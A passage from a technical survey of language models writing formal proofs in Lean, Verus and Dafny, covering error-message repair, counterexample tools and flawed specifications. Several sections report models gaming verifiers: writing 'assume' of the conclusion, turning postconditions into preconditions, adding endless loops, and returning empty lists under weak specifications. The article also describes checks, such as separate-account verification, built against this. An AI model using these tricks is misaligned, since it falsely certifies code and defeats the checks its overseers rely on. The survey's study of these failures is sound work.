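Ray and Goyal showed the model its rejected plan at every retry and had no resampling baseline, so some of their gains could also come from feedback undoing the harm of seeing that plan. Their main runs always used the most probable output, so fresh attempts would all have been the same, but the ranking held when they let Qwen's output vary. All such feedback depends on a check failing first. In a side experiment on 15 HumanEval tasks, all of Qwen's first answers passed the single visible test, including one that was wrong.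 The loop therefore accepted the wrong answer without giving any feedback.

### Anchoring, and when feedback is worth its cost

Anchoring is the most likely explanation of these results. A language model writes text that fits its prompt, and a complete failed attempt at the same task gives it a strong pattern to continue. New attempts therefore tend to resemble the failed one, and they may be less likely to succeed than attempts made from scratch. Feedback helps the model avoid the specific mistake, but the new attempts apparently remain similar to the old one. For Qwen, the correct error message reduced exact copies of the failed proof from 16.6% to 11.4%, while near copies stayed about as common as before.

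Resampling has no such problem, and it suits tasks that the model can already solve sometimes, but it can't help when p is practically zero. A model can't guess the conventions behind a hidden regex or the contents of a room it hasn't seen, however often it tries. A counterexample that supplies such facts can make an unlikely solution likely, which may be why the gains on regular expressions were so large. An error message about a fully stated theorem adds much less information. Li and Li suggest dropping the failed proof from the prompt, but they could not determine whether keeping the error message then helps.

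It is unclear how far this carries over to the strongest models. Qwen had thinking disabled, so it had to answer without reasoning first. A model that first reasons about why a proof failed might copy less and make better use of the message. Repair without feedback already affected the two models in the contest experiment differently. After eight revisions based only on the previous code, Qwen's average on the easiest of the 30 problems fell from 69.5 to 52.4, while GPT-OSS's rose from 73.8 to 88.1.

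Other direct evidence favors repair. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) found that refining proofs step by step beat repeated fresh attempts on both success per attempt and cost. Their agent used frontier models, searched Lean's library for lemmas and managed what stayed in the prompt. A library search can supply the new name of a renamed lemma, which the bare error message could not, and a managed history need not keep every failed proof in the prompt. Li and Li tested only raw histories of failed attempts, so this study doesn't contradict their Lean results.

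## Rust proofs: counterexamples that help, and proofs that assume their conclusion

Verus, which checks Rust programs, is like Lean in that it reports a failed proof without a concrete counterexample. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model construct counterexamples and use them to repair Verus proofs.

### What a Verus proof adds to the code

A program for Verus consists of executable code, a specification and proof annotations. The annotations have no effect on what the program does. They state intermediate facts that help the SMT solver get from the code to the postcondition. In a loop, the most important annotations are the invariants. This example, simplified from one by Yang and colleagues, adds the numbers from 1 to n:

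```
fn sum_to_n(n: nat) -> (result: nat)
    ensures result == n*(n+1)/2
{
    let mut i = 0;
    let mut sum = 0;
    while i < n
        invariant sum == i*(i+1)/2, i <= n
    {
        i = i + 1;
        sum = sum + i;
    }
    sum
}
```

Verus checks that the invariants hold before the loop starts, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition once the loop ends. When the loop ends, i < n is false and the invariant i <= n still holds, so i equals n and the sum is n(n+1)/2, as the postcondition requires.

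Suppose the model leaves out the invariant i <= n. The program is still correct, but Verus rejects it. When the loop ends, the remaining invariant and the fact that i is at least n allow the state n = 1, i = 2, sum = 3, which violates the postcondition because the sum should be 1. No run of the program reaches this state, so it is a counterexample to the proof and not to the program. The repair is to add an invariant that excludes it.

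An invariant can also be false, meaning that a real run breaks it, and then the model has to change or remove it. Verus may report "invariant not satisfied at end of loop body" in either case. A counterexample helps to tell the two apart if someone can work out whether the program can reach the state it shows.

### How ExVerus finds and blocks counterexamples

When a proof fails, Verus's own solver output is rarely usable. For a short program that finds the largest number in an array, Verus generated a solver query of 7,083 lines. The SMT solver Z3 answered "unknown" and left a 3,130-line log describing an array of 1,681 elements, most of them without values. ExVerus instead has the language model write a much smaller query about the program's own variables:

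1. The model writes a proof, and Verus checks it.
2. If Verus rejects the proof, the model writes a short Python script that describes the failing condition to Z3. The script may simplify the problem, for example by fixing an array's length at two. Z3 returns up to ten counterexamples.
3. If the error concerns an invariant, ExVerus tests each counterexample. It copies the loop body into a separate function, sets the variables to the counterexample's values, and asserts the invariants before and after the body. For an invariant that a pass fails to preserve, the assertions must hold before the body and fail after it.
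4. The model judges whether the program can reach these states. If it can, the invariant is wrong and needs replacing. If it can't, the invariants need strengthening.
5. The model writes five revised proofs. If Verus accepts none of them, ExVerus keeps the one that blocks the most counterexamples, meaning that those states no longer break the invariant, and starts another round. It stops after ten rounds.

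One benchmark program stores a total in sum[0], and the model proposed the invariant sum[0] <= i. Before the first loop iteration, i is 0 but sum[0] can hold any number, because the program hasn't set it yet. Z3 returned the counterexample i = 0, sum[0] = 1. The model identified this as a possible starting state and limited the invariant to i > 0, and Verus accepted the proof. AutoVerus, an earlier system with hand-written repair instructions for each type of error, had failed to fix the same error in 16 attempts.

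Only Verus's final check provides a guarantee. The test in step 3 confirms that a state breaks the invariant, but ExVerus relies on a language model's judgment of whether the program can reach that state. For errors that don't involve invariants, ExVerus doesn't test the counterexamples.

The array program shows how a simplified script can mislead. The intended invariant was that max equals one of the first i elements. The invariant printed in the paper is that there is a j such that *if* j is one of the first i positions, then nums[j] equals max. Any j outside those positions makes this true, so the invariant holds in every state and has no counterexample. Z3 still returned one, with the array [−1, −1], i = 1 and max = 0, apparently because the script considered only the array's two positions. This state was still useful feedback because it exposed a real gap, which is that the invariant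 doesn't constrain max. Replacing "if" with "and", so that j must be one of the first i positions and nums[j] must equal max, would fix it.

### How much the counterexamples added

The main experiments cover 309 tasks: 146 small programs from the VerusBench benchmark, 67 translated from Dafny, 28 longer ones based on LeetCode exercises, and 68 from HumanEval. The baselines include AutoVerus and a plain loop that returns Verus's error message to the model. Yang and colleagues also tested a reduced ExVerus that gives the model counterexamples and general repair advice but skips counterexample testing and the specialized repair step. The table totals the tasks solved across all four benchmarks, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

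| Method | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVerus | 100 | 122 | 197 |
| Error messages | 148 | 127 | 213 |
| Counterexamples, reduced system | 167 | 137 | 214 |
| Full ExVerus | 179 | 147 | 229 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of these models, the reduced system solved only one more task than the plain loop. The counterexamples helped the other two models more, perhaps because Sonnet can often work out the failing case from the error message. The rest of ExVerus added 10 to 15 solved tasks per model. Some of that gain may come from writing five candidates in every round, and the study has no baseline that resamples the same number of proofs. Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Coder and o4-mini, but the error-message results for these two models are swapped between two of the paper's tables.

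ExVerus's gains were mostly on tasks where invariants were the obstacle. With GPT-4o on VerusBench, it solved 46.5% of the tasks that need more than five invariants, compared with 17.4% for AutoVerus. AutoVerus did better on tasks whose proofs need extra assertions, solving 39.4% compared with 18.2% for ExVerus.

Yang and colleagues report that ExVerus solved 38% more tasks on average than AutoVerus, but this comparison is not very informative. AutoVerus's instructions were tailored to error messages from an August 2024 version of Verus. According to an appendix, its success rate with GPT-4o on VerusBench fell from 75.3% on that version to 52.7% on the July 2025 version. The main results list only 39.0% for what appears to be the same setup, without explaining the difference. ExVerus scored 51.4% in the main results, so if the appendix figure is right, it had no advantage over AutoVerus on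 VerusBench with GPT-4o.

The cost savings also depend on the model. With DeepSeek-V3.1, ExVerus cost $0.04 per task and took 12 minutes, while AutoVerus cost $0.17 and took 50 minutes. With GPT-4o, ExVerus cost $0.42 and AutoVerus cost $0.69, but ExVerus was slightly slower. The paper gives no costs for the plain loop, which would be the more useful comparison.

To test whether the models had memorized the benchmark, the researchers disguised VerusBench programs by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. On the resulting 266 tasks, DeepSeek's success rate rose from 61.3% with error messages to 65.4% with the reduced system and 81.6% with full ExVerus. Sonnet's rates were 86.8%, 85.7% and 90.6%, so for this model the counterexamples again made little difference without the rest of the system.

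In a separate test, ExVerus had one round to repair each of 187 proofs with a single faulty invariant. It fixed 106 using ten counterexamples and 100 using one, a difference that could be due to chance. Success depended more on whether the revised proof blocked a counterexample. When ExVerus used only one counterexample, Verus accepted 71% of the revisions that blocked it and 25% of those that didn't.

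### Returning the mistaken step in the model's reasoning

A counterexample shows that the invariants are inadequate, but the model still has to find its mistake. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a tool for C programs that looks for the mistake directly.

In one example, a counter j runs from 1 to m, and each pass of the loop adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it. The goal is to prove that a ends between −m and m. The model correctly proposed that a always lies between −(j−1) and j−1, but omitted the condition that j never exceeds m+1. When the feedback was only that the invariants were correct but insufficient, the model replaced the useful one with −m ≤ a ≤ m. That doesn't work as an invariant, because a pass that starts with a = m can raise a to m+1.

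LORIS instead prompts the model for a step-by-step argument that its invariants are sufficient. A language model translates the main steps into logical implications, and an SMT solver checks each one. Here one step derived j = m+1 from j > m. The solver rejected this implication because j could also be m+2. LORIS returned that step to the model as the error, and the model added the missing bound.

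A counterexample for the same failure, such as m = 1, j = 3, a = 2, would satisfy the proposed invariants and violate the goal, but the model would have to infer that j is the value that can't occur. LORIS's message already identifies j as the problem. The message can do this only if the written argument contains the same gap as the invariants and the translation into logic is accurate. A mistranslation can waste a round but can't cause a false acceptance, because a separate verifier, Frama-C, checks the final invariants.

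With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 programs in the main benchmark and 47 of 50 that involve nonlinear arithmetic. The paper also reports an overall success rate of 93.1% on the main benchmark, which must measure something else, since 445 of 460 is 96.7%. These programs are in C, and LORIS handles one loop at a time, so the results don't show whether its feedback is better than ExVerus's.

### Verified programs without a proof

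Both tools help a model find a real proof. But a model can skip the proof with "assume" or another of Verus's trust markers. These include "admit", which accepts whatever remains to be proved, and "external_body", which accepts a function's postcondition without checking its code. Programmers need these markers for facts about hardware or outside libraries that Verus can't check.

Di, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems*, trained a small model to write Verus proofs and found that models misused these markers. One task was to verify a function that returns true exactly when every number in a list is below a threshold t. The result, slightly simplified, was:

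```
fn below_threshold(l: &[i32], t: i32) -> (result: bool)
    ensures result == forall|i: int|
        0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t
{
    for i in 0..l.len() {
        if l[i] >= t { return false; }
    }
    assume(forall|i: int| 0 <= i < l.len() ==> l[i] < t);
    true
}
```

A real proof would use the invariant that every number checked so far is below t. The model instead wrote "assume" followed by the conclusion, and Verus accepted it. The code happens to be correct, but Verus's acceptance is no evidence of that. If someone deleted the loop, the function would return true for every list, and Verus would still accept it.

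The most common trick in Di and colleagues' data was to change the specification. In one case, the model moved a lemma's postconditions into its preconditions, so the lemma assumed the facts it was supposed to prove. Another program entered an endless loop just before returning its result, so it never returned and trivially met any postcondition. Verus has since prevented this by requiring each loop to have a stated quantity that decreases until the loop ends.

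The paper gives no figures for how often such proofs appeared. It reports that smaller models are especially prone to writing them and that this tendency grows during training unless a filter removes the proofs.

Some assumptions are open and deliberate. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to verify a doubly linked list, a chain in which each item points to the next and the previous one. They reduced the number of "assume" statements from 75 to 11 and reported the result as "45 verified, 0 errors, 11 assumes". All 11 concern the same unproven connection between the chain of pointers and the sequence of items it represents. This is a reasonable way to report unfinished work, but someone who saw only "45 verified, 0 errors" would think the proof was complete.

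### Comparing the finished proof with the original task

Di and colleagues reject a proof if it changes the specification of any function in the task or adds a trust marker. *TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to proofs about distributed systems. Its tasks come from descriptions written in TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system's state can change over time. The researchers translate them into Verus, where language-model agents try to prove properties such as "no two machines lead the cluster at once".

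A proof must pass two automatic checks after Verus accepts it:

- **The task is unchanged.** A program compares the finished file with the original. The executable code, preconditions and postconditions must be the same, as must the definitions they rely on. The definitions matter because a model could leave the postcondition "the list is valid" alone and redefine "valid" so that every list qualifies. The agent may add lemmas and other proof material but may not delete anything.
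- **The proof adds no trust markers.** Another program rejects any marker that was absent from the original task. It also finds disguised ones, such as "admit" imported under another name or "assume(false)" hidden inside a macro. Markers already in the task can stay, because the task may depend on trusted facts.

The proving agent can run commands on the machine, so it might try to approve its own work. To prevent this, the checks run under a separate user account, and only that account can accept a proof into the final version. The agent can request acceptance, but it can't alter the checks or the signed record of their results.

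With this setup, the agents proved 3,094 of the 5,160 usable tasks that a rule-based translator had produced. They also proved 492 of 500 tasks translated by a language model, all chosen from properties already proved in the rule-based version.

Strelbytska and colleagues then tested 11 models on 40 of the properties, in both translations, with three samples per task and up to ten verification attempts per sample. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro solved all 40 in both translations, while gpt-oss-120b solved none. The models returned only the body of the proof and the test program restored the rest of the file, so the models had little room to edit the task. On the 150 VerusBench tasks, however, they returned the whole file.

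The paper doesn't compare results with and without the checks, but its failure analysis allows an estimate of their effect. The analysis covers tasks on which all three of a model's samples failed, and counts the samples that Verus accepted but the checks rejected for editing the task's code or specification. These made up 5% of 1,065 failed samples on VerusBench and at most 1% on the TLA+ tasks. The table shows the four models with the highest shares on VerusBench, with counts calculated from the percentages.

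| Model | Unsolved tasks, of 150 | Failed samples on them | Accepted by Verus, rejected for edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-terra | 22 | 66 | 18 |
| Grok-4.5 | 7 | 21 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17 | 51 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38 | 114 | 11 |

GPT-5.6-terra's 18 rejected samples must have come from 6 to 18 tasks, so without the checks the model would have appeared to solve between 134 and 146 tasks instead of 128. Some of these edits may not have been gaming, because the comparison also rejects harmless changes to the code. The analysis doesn't count added trust markers separately, so it doesn't show how often models assumed what they were supposed to prove.

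### What the checks miss

Both checks compare the finished proof with the task as the agent received it, so they can't detect an error that was already in the task. A translator might add an assumption to make a property provable, which would then count as part of the task. For the 40 test tasks, Strelbytska and colleagues compared the assumptions with the TLA+ source and excluded tasks with invented assumptions. They also found a pair of translations that stated opposite claims. For the full collection, they acknowledge that nothing guarantees a faithful translation and that it is hard to decide when an extra assumption is fair.

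A fault in the TLA+ source can also make a proof worthless. One task was to prove that a protocol for choosing a leader in a cluster of machines never lets two machines lead in the same term. The agent first claimed this was false and described ten steps that would produce two leaders. A second language model, which reviews such claims, found that the first step was impossible because it required the set of messages to have two different values at once. The agent then proved the property. But a similar contradiction prevents any machine in a cluster of two or more from becoming a candidate, so the property holds only because the protocol, as written, never elects anyone. The proof is genuine and passes both checks, and only the review revealed the problem.

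The marker check also misses any way of avoiding a proof that isn't on its list. The endless loop in Di and colleagues' example contains no trust marker and leaves the specification unchanged. Strelbytska and colleagues' comparison would catch it as a change to the executable code. Di and colleagues' published comparison would have missed it because it covers only specifications. They relied on the change to Verus instead.

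An assumed proof is a different failure from a weak specification. Verus did prove the stated property of the leader protocol, but the description of the system was faulty. The threshold function's postcondition is exactly what the user wants, but it was assumed, not proved. A program can find the added "assume" without knowing the user's intent, and the remedy is to require a real proof of the same statement. If a Dafny specification lacks a postcondition from the start, a program has no marker to find and no earlier version to compare it with.

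## Programs verified against weak or missing specifications

A proof can pass all the checks that researchers apply to Rust proofs and still certify the wrong program because the specification was weak from the start. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives a short example in Lean. Vericoding is the paper's term for having a language model write a program and a proof of its correctness from a formal specification.

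The task should have asked for a function that sorts a list of integers and removes duplicates. Write l for the input list, r for the result and count(x, r) for the number of times x occurs in r. The specification requires r to be in ascending order and to meet this condition:

∀x ( x ∈ r ↔ (x ∈ l ∧ count(x, r) = 1) )

At first sight, this means that r contains the elements of l, once each. But the model wrote a function that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted it. The proof is complete and needs only four steps:

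1. Take any integer x. The empty list does not contain x, so the left side of the equivalence is false.
2. The number x occurs zero times in the empty list, so count(x, r) = 1 is false. The right side needs both of its parts to be true, so it is false too, even if l contains x.
3. An equivalence between two false statements is true, so the condition holds for every x.
4. The empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so it counts as sorted.

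The condition mistakenly counts occurrences in the result. If r leaves out an element of l, that element's count is zero and both sides are false, so the condition never requires the result to contain any element. A test in the task file expects [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123]. The specification accepts that list and also the 63 others formed by leaving out some or all of its six elements.

The condition has to be split into two statements: x is in r exactly when it is in l, and every element of r occurs once. Moving a bracket so that count(x, r) = 1 stands outside the equivalence would not repair it, because r would then have to contain every integer.

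This is verifier gaming by the definition used here. But the model received no natural-language description of the task. Although it might have guessed the intent from the formula, returning the empty list correctly solves the task it was given. Bursuc and colleagues call the example an exploit in one place and elsewhere write that models "correctly" gave trivial solutions when specifications were weak.

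### How common the flaws were

The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, of which 10,868 remained after the researchers' quality checks. A language model translated many of the specifications from one of these languages to another. On most tasks, nine models each had five attempts, and they saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. The main results cover a little over 2,000 tasks per language.

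| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

A script rejected outputs that used "sorry" or "assume", or that changed the specification, but it could not detect specifications that were already weak. To find these, the researchers inspected five successful outputs for each combination of language and source, at most 125 in total. Roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. In about a quarter of the inspected successes, then, the model had solved a different task from the intended one. The sample is small and gives every source equal weight, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be much higher or lower.

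Some of the flawed specifications are much weaker than the one for sorting. The specification for convolution, an operation that combines two lists of numbers, requires only that the result have the right length, so a list of zeros of that length passes. In another task, the translating model replaced the definition of a valid input with "true".

Weak specifications can also raise a benchmark's scores. One benchmark's main results exclude 4,006 Lean tasks because their specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of these, about twice its rate on the other Lean tasks. The two sets differ in other ways, but someone comparing only the success rates would conclude that the model was better at the tasks with weaker specifications.

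These rates are a year old, and proofs have since become much easier for models to write. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 Lean theorems about 1,007 programs from VeriContest, a newer benchmark, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem. The researchers work for a company that verifies code for customers, but Lean checked every proof and rejected any that relied on unproved assumptions. However, the agents received ready-made specifications, and the researchers leave open how well the method works when someone has to write them from scratch.

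### Three properties behind one number

Reports on verified code often give a single figure, the share of programs that the verifier accepts. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that this figure hides three separate properties:

- acceptance, which means that the verifier raises no objection to the program;
- reference, which means that the program's postcondition uses the definitions in a separate specification file;
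- fidelity, which means that the specification captures what the user asked for.

For reference, they propose an automatic check called the ensures-binding gate. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the postconditions of a Dafny method. Let Preds(S) be the names of all predicates and functions that the specification file S defines, and let Ids(Eᵢ) be the names that occur in postcondition Eᵢ. The method passes if

n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i ∃p ∈ Preds(S) : p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)

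The method must have at least one postcondition that mentions something from the specification file. The check reads the program text without running a solver and takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

Suppose the specification file defines a predicate MaxCorrect, which describes the largest number in a list. A method that returns 0 and promises only that its result is at least 0 passes Dafny but fails the gate, because it never mentions MaxCorrect. That is the kind of error the gate is designed to catch. But suppose MaxCorrect itself is too weak:

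```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int)
{ r >= 0 }

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{ r := 0; }
```

This method passes both Dafny and the gate, and it returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

The gate also rejects some good specifications. The repaired postcondition for the maximum of two integers describes the result completely, but it fails the gate because it states the condition directly instead of naming a predicate. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that passing the gate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good specification.

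### Programs with no postcondition

Their first experiment reproduces a 2025 pipeline in which a language model writes Dafny code that a compiler turns into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, making ten attempts per problem. The two percentages in the table are shares of the programs that Dafny accepted.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
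|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 1,625 | 2,217 | 9,731 |
| With any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Passing the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Passing the benchmark's tests | 1,270 | 1,445 | 5,819 |

The HumanEval test result is for the extended tests; 1,519 programs passed the original ones.

Dafny accepted 99.1% of the HumanEval programs, but only 1.9% of those passed the gate. This gap is not evidence of gaming, because the prompt contained no instruction to write a postcondition. The model followed the prompt's worked example, which shows a method without a postcondition, followed by test cases written as "expect" statements. Dafny assumes these statements during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Dafny showed that most of the programs terminate and avoid errors such as reading past the end of a list, which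 is useful but does not show that they compute the right answer.

About 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition, so a user who took "verified" to mean "proved to do what I asked" would be wrong about nearly all of them. The gate result is less informative than this share because the pipeline had no convention of naming predicates in a separate file.

On HumanEval, at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs (22%) failed the extended tests. On LiveCodeBench, about 40% of the accepted programs failed the tests, including a few that did not compile to Python or run in the test setup. Most of these false acceptances are probably ordinary bugs that no postcondition ruled out.

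On HumanEval, 80.2% of the programs with a postcondition passed the original tests, compared with 94.2% of those without one. Programs with postconditions also passed less often on the other two benchmarks. The model may write postconditions mostly for harder problems, so these results do not show that writing them makes programs worse.

### Verified programs that failed held-out tests

The second experiment tests VCG, Vempaty and colleagues' own system, which always requires a postcondition. VCG divides the work among seven agents, including one that writes the specification, one that writes the program, and one that revises the proof until Dafny and the gate both accept it. Dafny then translates the result into Rust. Because the gate is part of the loop, all 18,008 verified components passed it by design, so VCG's perfect score on the gate is uninformative. In an audit done before VCG enforced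 the gate, about 27% of the components that Dafny accepted failed it, though the researchers write that this estimate still needs checking against the original records.

They ran VCG on two sets of Rust problems: a Rust version of MBPP and 687 LeetCode problems from the benchmark that Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *VeriContest*. A program counted as fully verified only if every component passed.

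| | Attempts | Fully verified | Failed held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

A fully verified program should meet its specification, so a failed test suggests that the specification allowed a wrong answer. But the cause could also be an error in the translation to Rust, a fault in the code that connects the program to the tests, a wrong test, or a timeout. The researchers did not sort the 353 failures by cause. The percentages therefore include every test failure by a fully verified program, and the share caused by weak specifications is unknown.

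These rates are lower than those of the reproduced pipeline, but the comparison is unfair. The languages and problems differ, and VCG's rates exclude attempts it could not fully verify, which were almost half on MBPP-Rust and more than three quarters on VeriContest. The remaining programs probably solve easier problems. The researchers also designed VCG around the gate, while the other pipeline's prompt steered the model away from postconditions. A fairer experiment would give the same model the same problems and budget, and vary only whether the prompt asks for a postcondition.

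The results contain no evidence that VCG's model exploited weak specifications, knowingly or not. The same model wrote both the specification and the program, so if it misunderstood the problem, it could easily have made the same mistake in both.

### Running a postcondition on wrong outputs

One way to find a weak specification is to give it wrong answers and see whether it accepts them. Xie and colleagues built Post2Exe to do this. It turns a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that checks whether the postcondition holds for a given input and output. A complete postcondition should accept every right output and reject every wrong one.

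The right outputs come from reference programs that the websites LeetCode and Codeforces accepted. The wrong ones come from three sources. A language model writes five subtly broken versions of each reference program, and the researchers keep those that pass some tests but not all. Another tool makes small mechanical changes to the code, such as swapping an operator. A script also alters the right outputs directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or dropping the end of a list. The median problem has about 270 right outputs and 2,600 wrong ones.

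One LeetCode problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent. The original postcondition accepted [−9, −8], which can't be positions in any list. The researchers then required each position to be −1 or non-negative.

Post2Exe could convert 854 of the benchmark's 1,006 postconditions, and 60 of those (7%) were incomplete. Experts had already reviewed the specifications and corrected 45 of them, so this is good evidence that human review misses weak postconditions. Reviewers checked the other 152 by hand and found 13 more incomplete ones.

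One fault the reviewers caught resembles the empty-list example. The task is to find how many large and small burgers use up a given number of tomato and cheese slices, and to return an empty list if no combination works. The specification required that a solution exist whenever the program returned two numbers, but it did not require the program to return two numbers whenever a solution existed, so a program could satisfy it by always returning the empty list. The two reviewers initially disagreed about this case, then replaced "if" with "if and only if".

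Post2Exe can miss a fault in two ways. It tests a postcondition on only the 2,600 wrong outputs generated, so the postcondition can reject them all and still accept a different wrong output. It also can't convert some logical statements, such as those about infinitely many values. This left 5.3% of the easy LeetCode problems unconverted, and 18.0% of the hard ones.

The method also needs correct outputs from a source independent of the specification. VeriContest has them because the websites had already judged the reference programs. A new program usually has no such judge. If the same model writes both the specification and the reference program, a misunderstanding that affects both will cause wrong outputs to be labeled correct.

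### Correct programs with faulty specifications

Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's checks to the 1,316 VCG programs that were fully verified and had passed the held-out tests. Only 535 (40.7%) passed every check. The checks cover the precondition, the postcondition, the code and the proof, and the paper does not break down the failures by check. But all these programs had passed Dafny and the tests, so the specification is the most likely cause in most of the other 781 cases. A user would be happy with such a program, but its proof would not guarantee everything they asked for and might not catch a mistake in a later change to the code.

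Writing a specification is harder for models than writing the program. Given a natural-language description, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of VeriContest's problems but a correct specification for only 57.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote correct code for 95.4% and a correct specification for 27.2%. A specification counts as correct only if its precondition is equivalent to the reference precondition and its postcondition either classifies the test outputs correctly or satisfies a human reviewer, so some failures may be minor. Still, a gap this large means that a model's own specification is a weak basis for trusting its code.

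In May 2026, proofs were an even greater obstacle. GPT-5.5 proved only 13.8% of the programs on its first attempt, even when given the code and specification. On 200 problems, its success rate rose to 20.5% with ten independent attempts and to 48.5% with ten rounds of repair using Verus's error messages. Repair had at most one more attempt than resampling, which can't explain a difference of 28 points. So the failed proof and its error messages were clearly useful for this model, unlike in the Lean experiments with smaller models. The specification stayed fixed, so the error messages could not improve it.

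The later Lean proofs depended on the same kind of specification test. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate all 1,007 Verus specifications in a form their tools could translate, and an agent wrote 239 of the new versions. They tested the restated specifications on VeriContest's right and wrong outputs, which confirmed 658. They report that reviews of the rest found none that was wrong or weaker than the original. But by their own counts, they reviewed only 40 of the 178 specifications in two groups that the tests could not check, which seems to leave 138 neither tested nor reviewed. A Lean proof that a program meets one of these specifications is valid even if the specification is too weak.

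### Proving that only one output fits

A second method needs no test outputs. In *VeriEquivBench*, Zeng, Che and colleagues (2026) propose an equivalence score, which requires two proofs. Write φ(x, y) for the statement that output y meets the specification on input x, and P(x) for the program's output. Dafny must prove both of these:

∀x φ(x, P(x))

∀x ∀y ( φ(x, y) → y = P(x) )

The first proof is ordinary verification, which shows that the program's output meets the specification. The second proof must show that any output meeting the specification is the program's output. Both proofs can succeed only if the specification allows exactly one output for each input.

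A correct program for the maximum of two integers might have r ≥ a as its only postcondition. On the input (3, 5) it returns 5, but 4 also meets the postcondition, so the second statement is false and the pair gets no credit. The empty-list program would also fail, because its specification allows longer lists too.

The pass rates on this test for three older collections of Dafny programs were 76% for DafnySynthesis, 61% for CloverBench and 43% for DafnyBench. The failures probably overstate how many specifications are faulty. Some tasks rightly allow several answers. A search for a number that occurs twice in a list may return either position, and a specification that permits both fails the test. A failed proof may also mean only that Dafny could not find one. One of the published faults seems not to be a fault. The specification for swapping the first and last elements of an array failed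 because it did not state that the array keeps its length, but Dafny arrays can never change length, so adding that clause rules out no program.

The test has a more serious weakness when a model writes both the program and the specification. Suppose a user asks for the maximum of two integers, a and b. If the model writes a program that always returns a, along with the specification r = a, the test passes even though the program is wrong. The score shows that the code and specification match each other, not that they meet the user's request.

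Zeng and colleagues asked models to write matching programs and specifications for new algorithmic problems. GPT-5 had the highest rate of equivalent pairs, at only 2.65%, and many of those pairs solved a simplified version of the problem that did not meet the requirements. The researchers call this reward hacking. It fits the definition of verifier gaming used here, but the numbers are small, and a model may also simplify a problem because it cannot solve the full version.

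To catch such cases, their method also has a language model translate the specification back into English so the user can compare it with the request. In the experiments, Claude 4 took the user's place.

### Comparing code, specification and documentation

Checking several descriptions of a program against each other is an older idea. Clover, which Sun, Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares code, a formal specification and documentation in ordinary language. If the three disagree, at least one must be wrong. Dafny checks whether the code meets the specification, and language models make the comparisons that involve the documentation.

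Clover's reviewers found errors in five of the 50 expert-written specifications they examined in DafnySynthesis. Zeng and colleagues used the equivalence score to find problems in nine more, and they argue that judgments by language models are too unreliable for this purpose. But the last step of their own method depends on such a judgment, because no formal proof can compare a specification with an English request. The results of claimcheck suggest that current models do this comparison fairly well but still make mistakes.

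Even a perfect comparison can miss errors if the model also wrote the documentation, because agreement among three texts from the same model shows only that the model was consistent. The comparison is more useful when the English text is the user's original request, but any ambiguity in the request remains.

### When one model writes everything

Variations on the sorting task show how the three methods differ. Suppose the user asks for "the unique elements of the list, in order" and expects [5, 3, 5, 2] to become [2, 3, 5]. The model writes both the program and the specification, and they have one of these faults:

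| Fault | Running right and wrong outputs | Equivalence score | Comparison with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification allows elements to be left out; the program returns an empty list | Detects it, because [2, 3] passes | Detects it, because several outputs fit | May miss it, because the formula looks right |
| The specification requires an empty list; the program returns one | Detects it, because [2, 3, 5] fails | Misses it | Should detect it |
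| Both treat "unique" as "occurring exactly once", so the result is [2, 3] | Misses it if the same model supplies the right outputs | Misses it | Misses it if the judge reads "unique" the same way |

Errors are hardest to find when a model misreads the request and writes both the program and the specification from that misreading. The program, specification and proof are then consistent with each other, and a second specification from the same model would probably be consistent with them too. A different model as judge helps only if it interprets the request differently. Training that rewards a model for passing the verifier could make this problem worse, because a weak specification is easier to satisfy.

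Information from outside the model can expose the mistake. VeriContest gets it from the websites that judged the reference programs, and AutoCedar gets it from the person who reviews the floors and ceilings. Here, one example from the user would be enough. If the user states that [5, 3, 5, 2] should give [2, 3, 5], the program and its specification both fail on that example.

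## Training a model with the verifier as its reward

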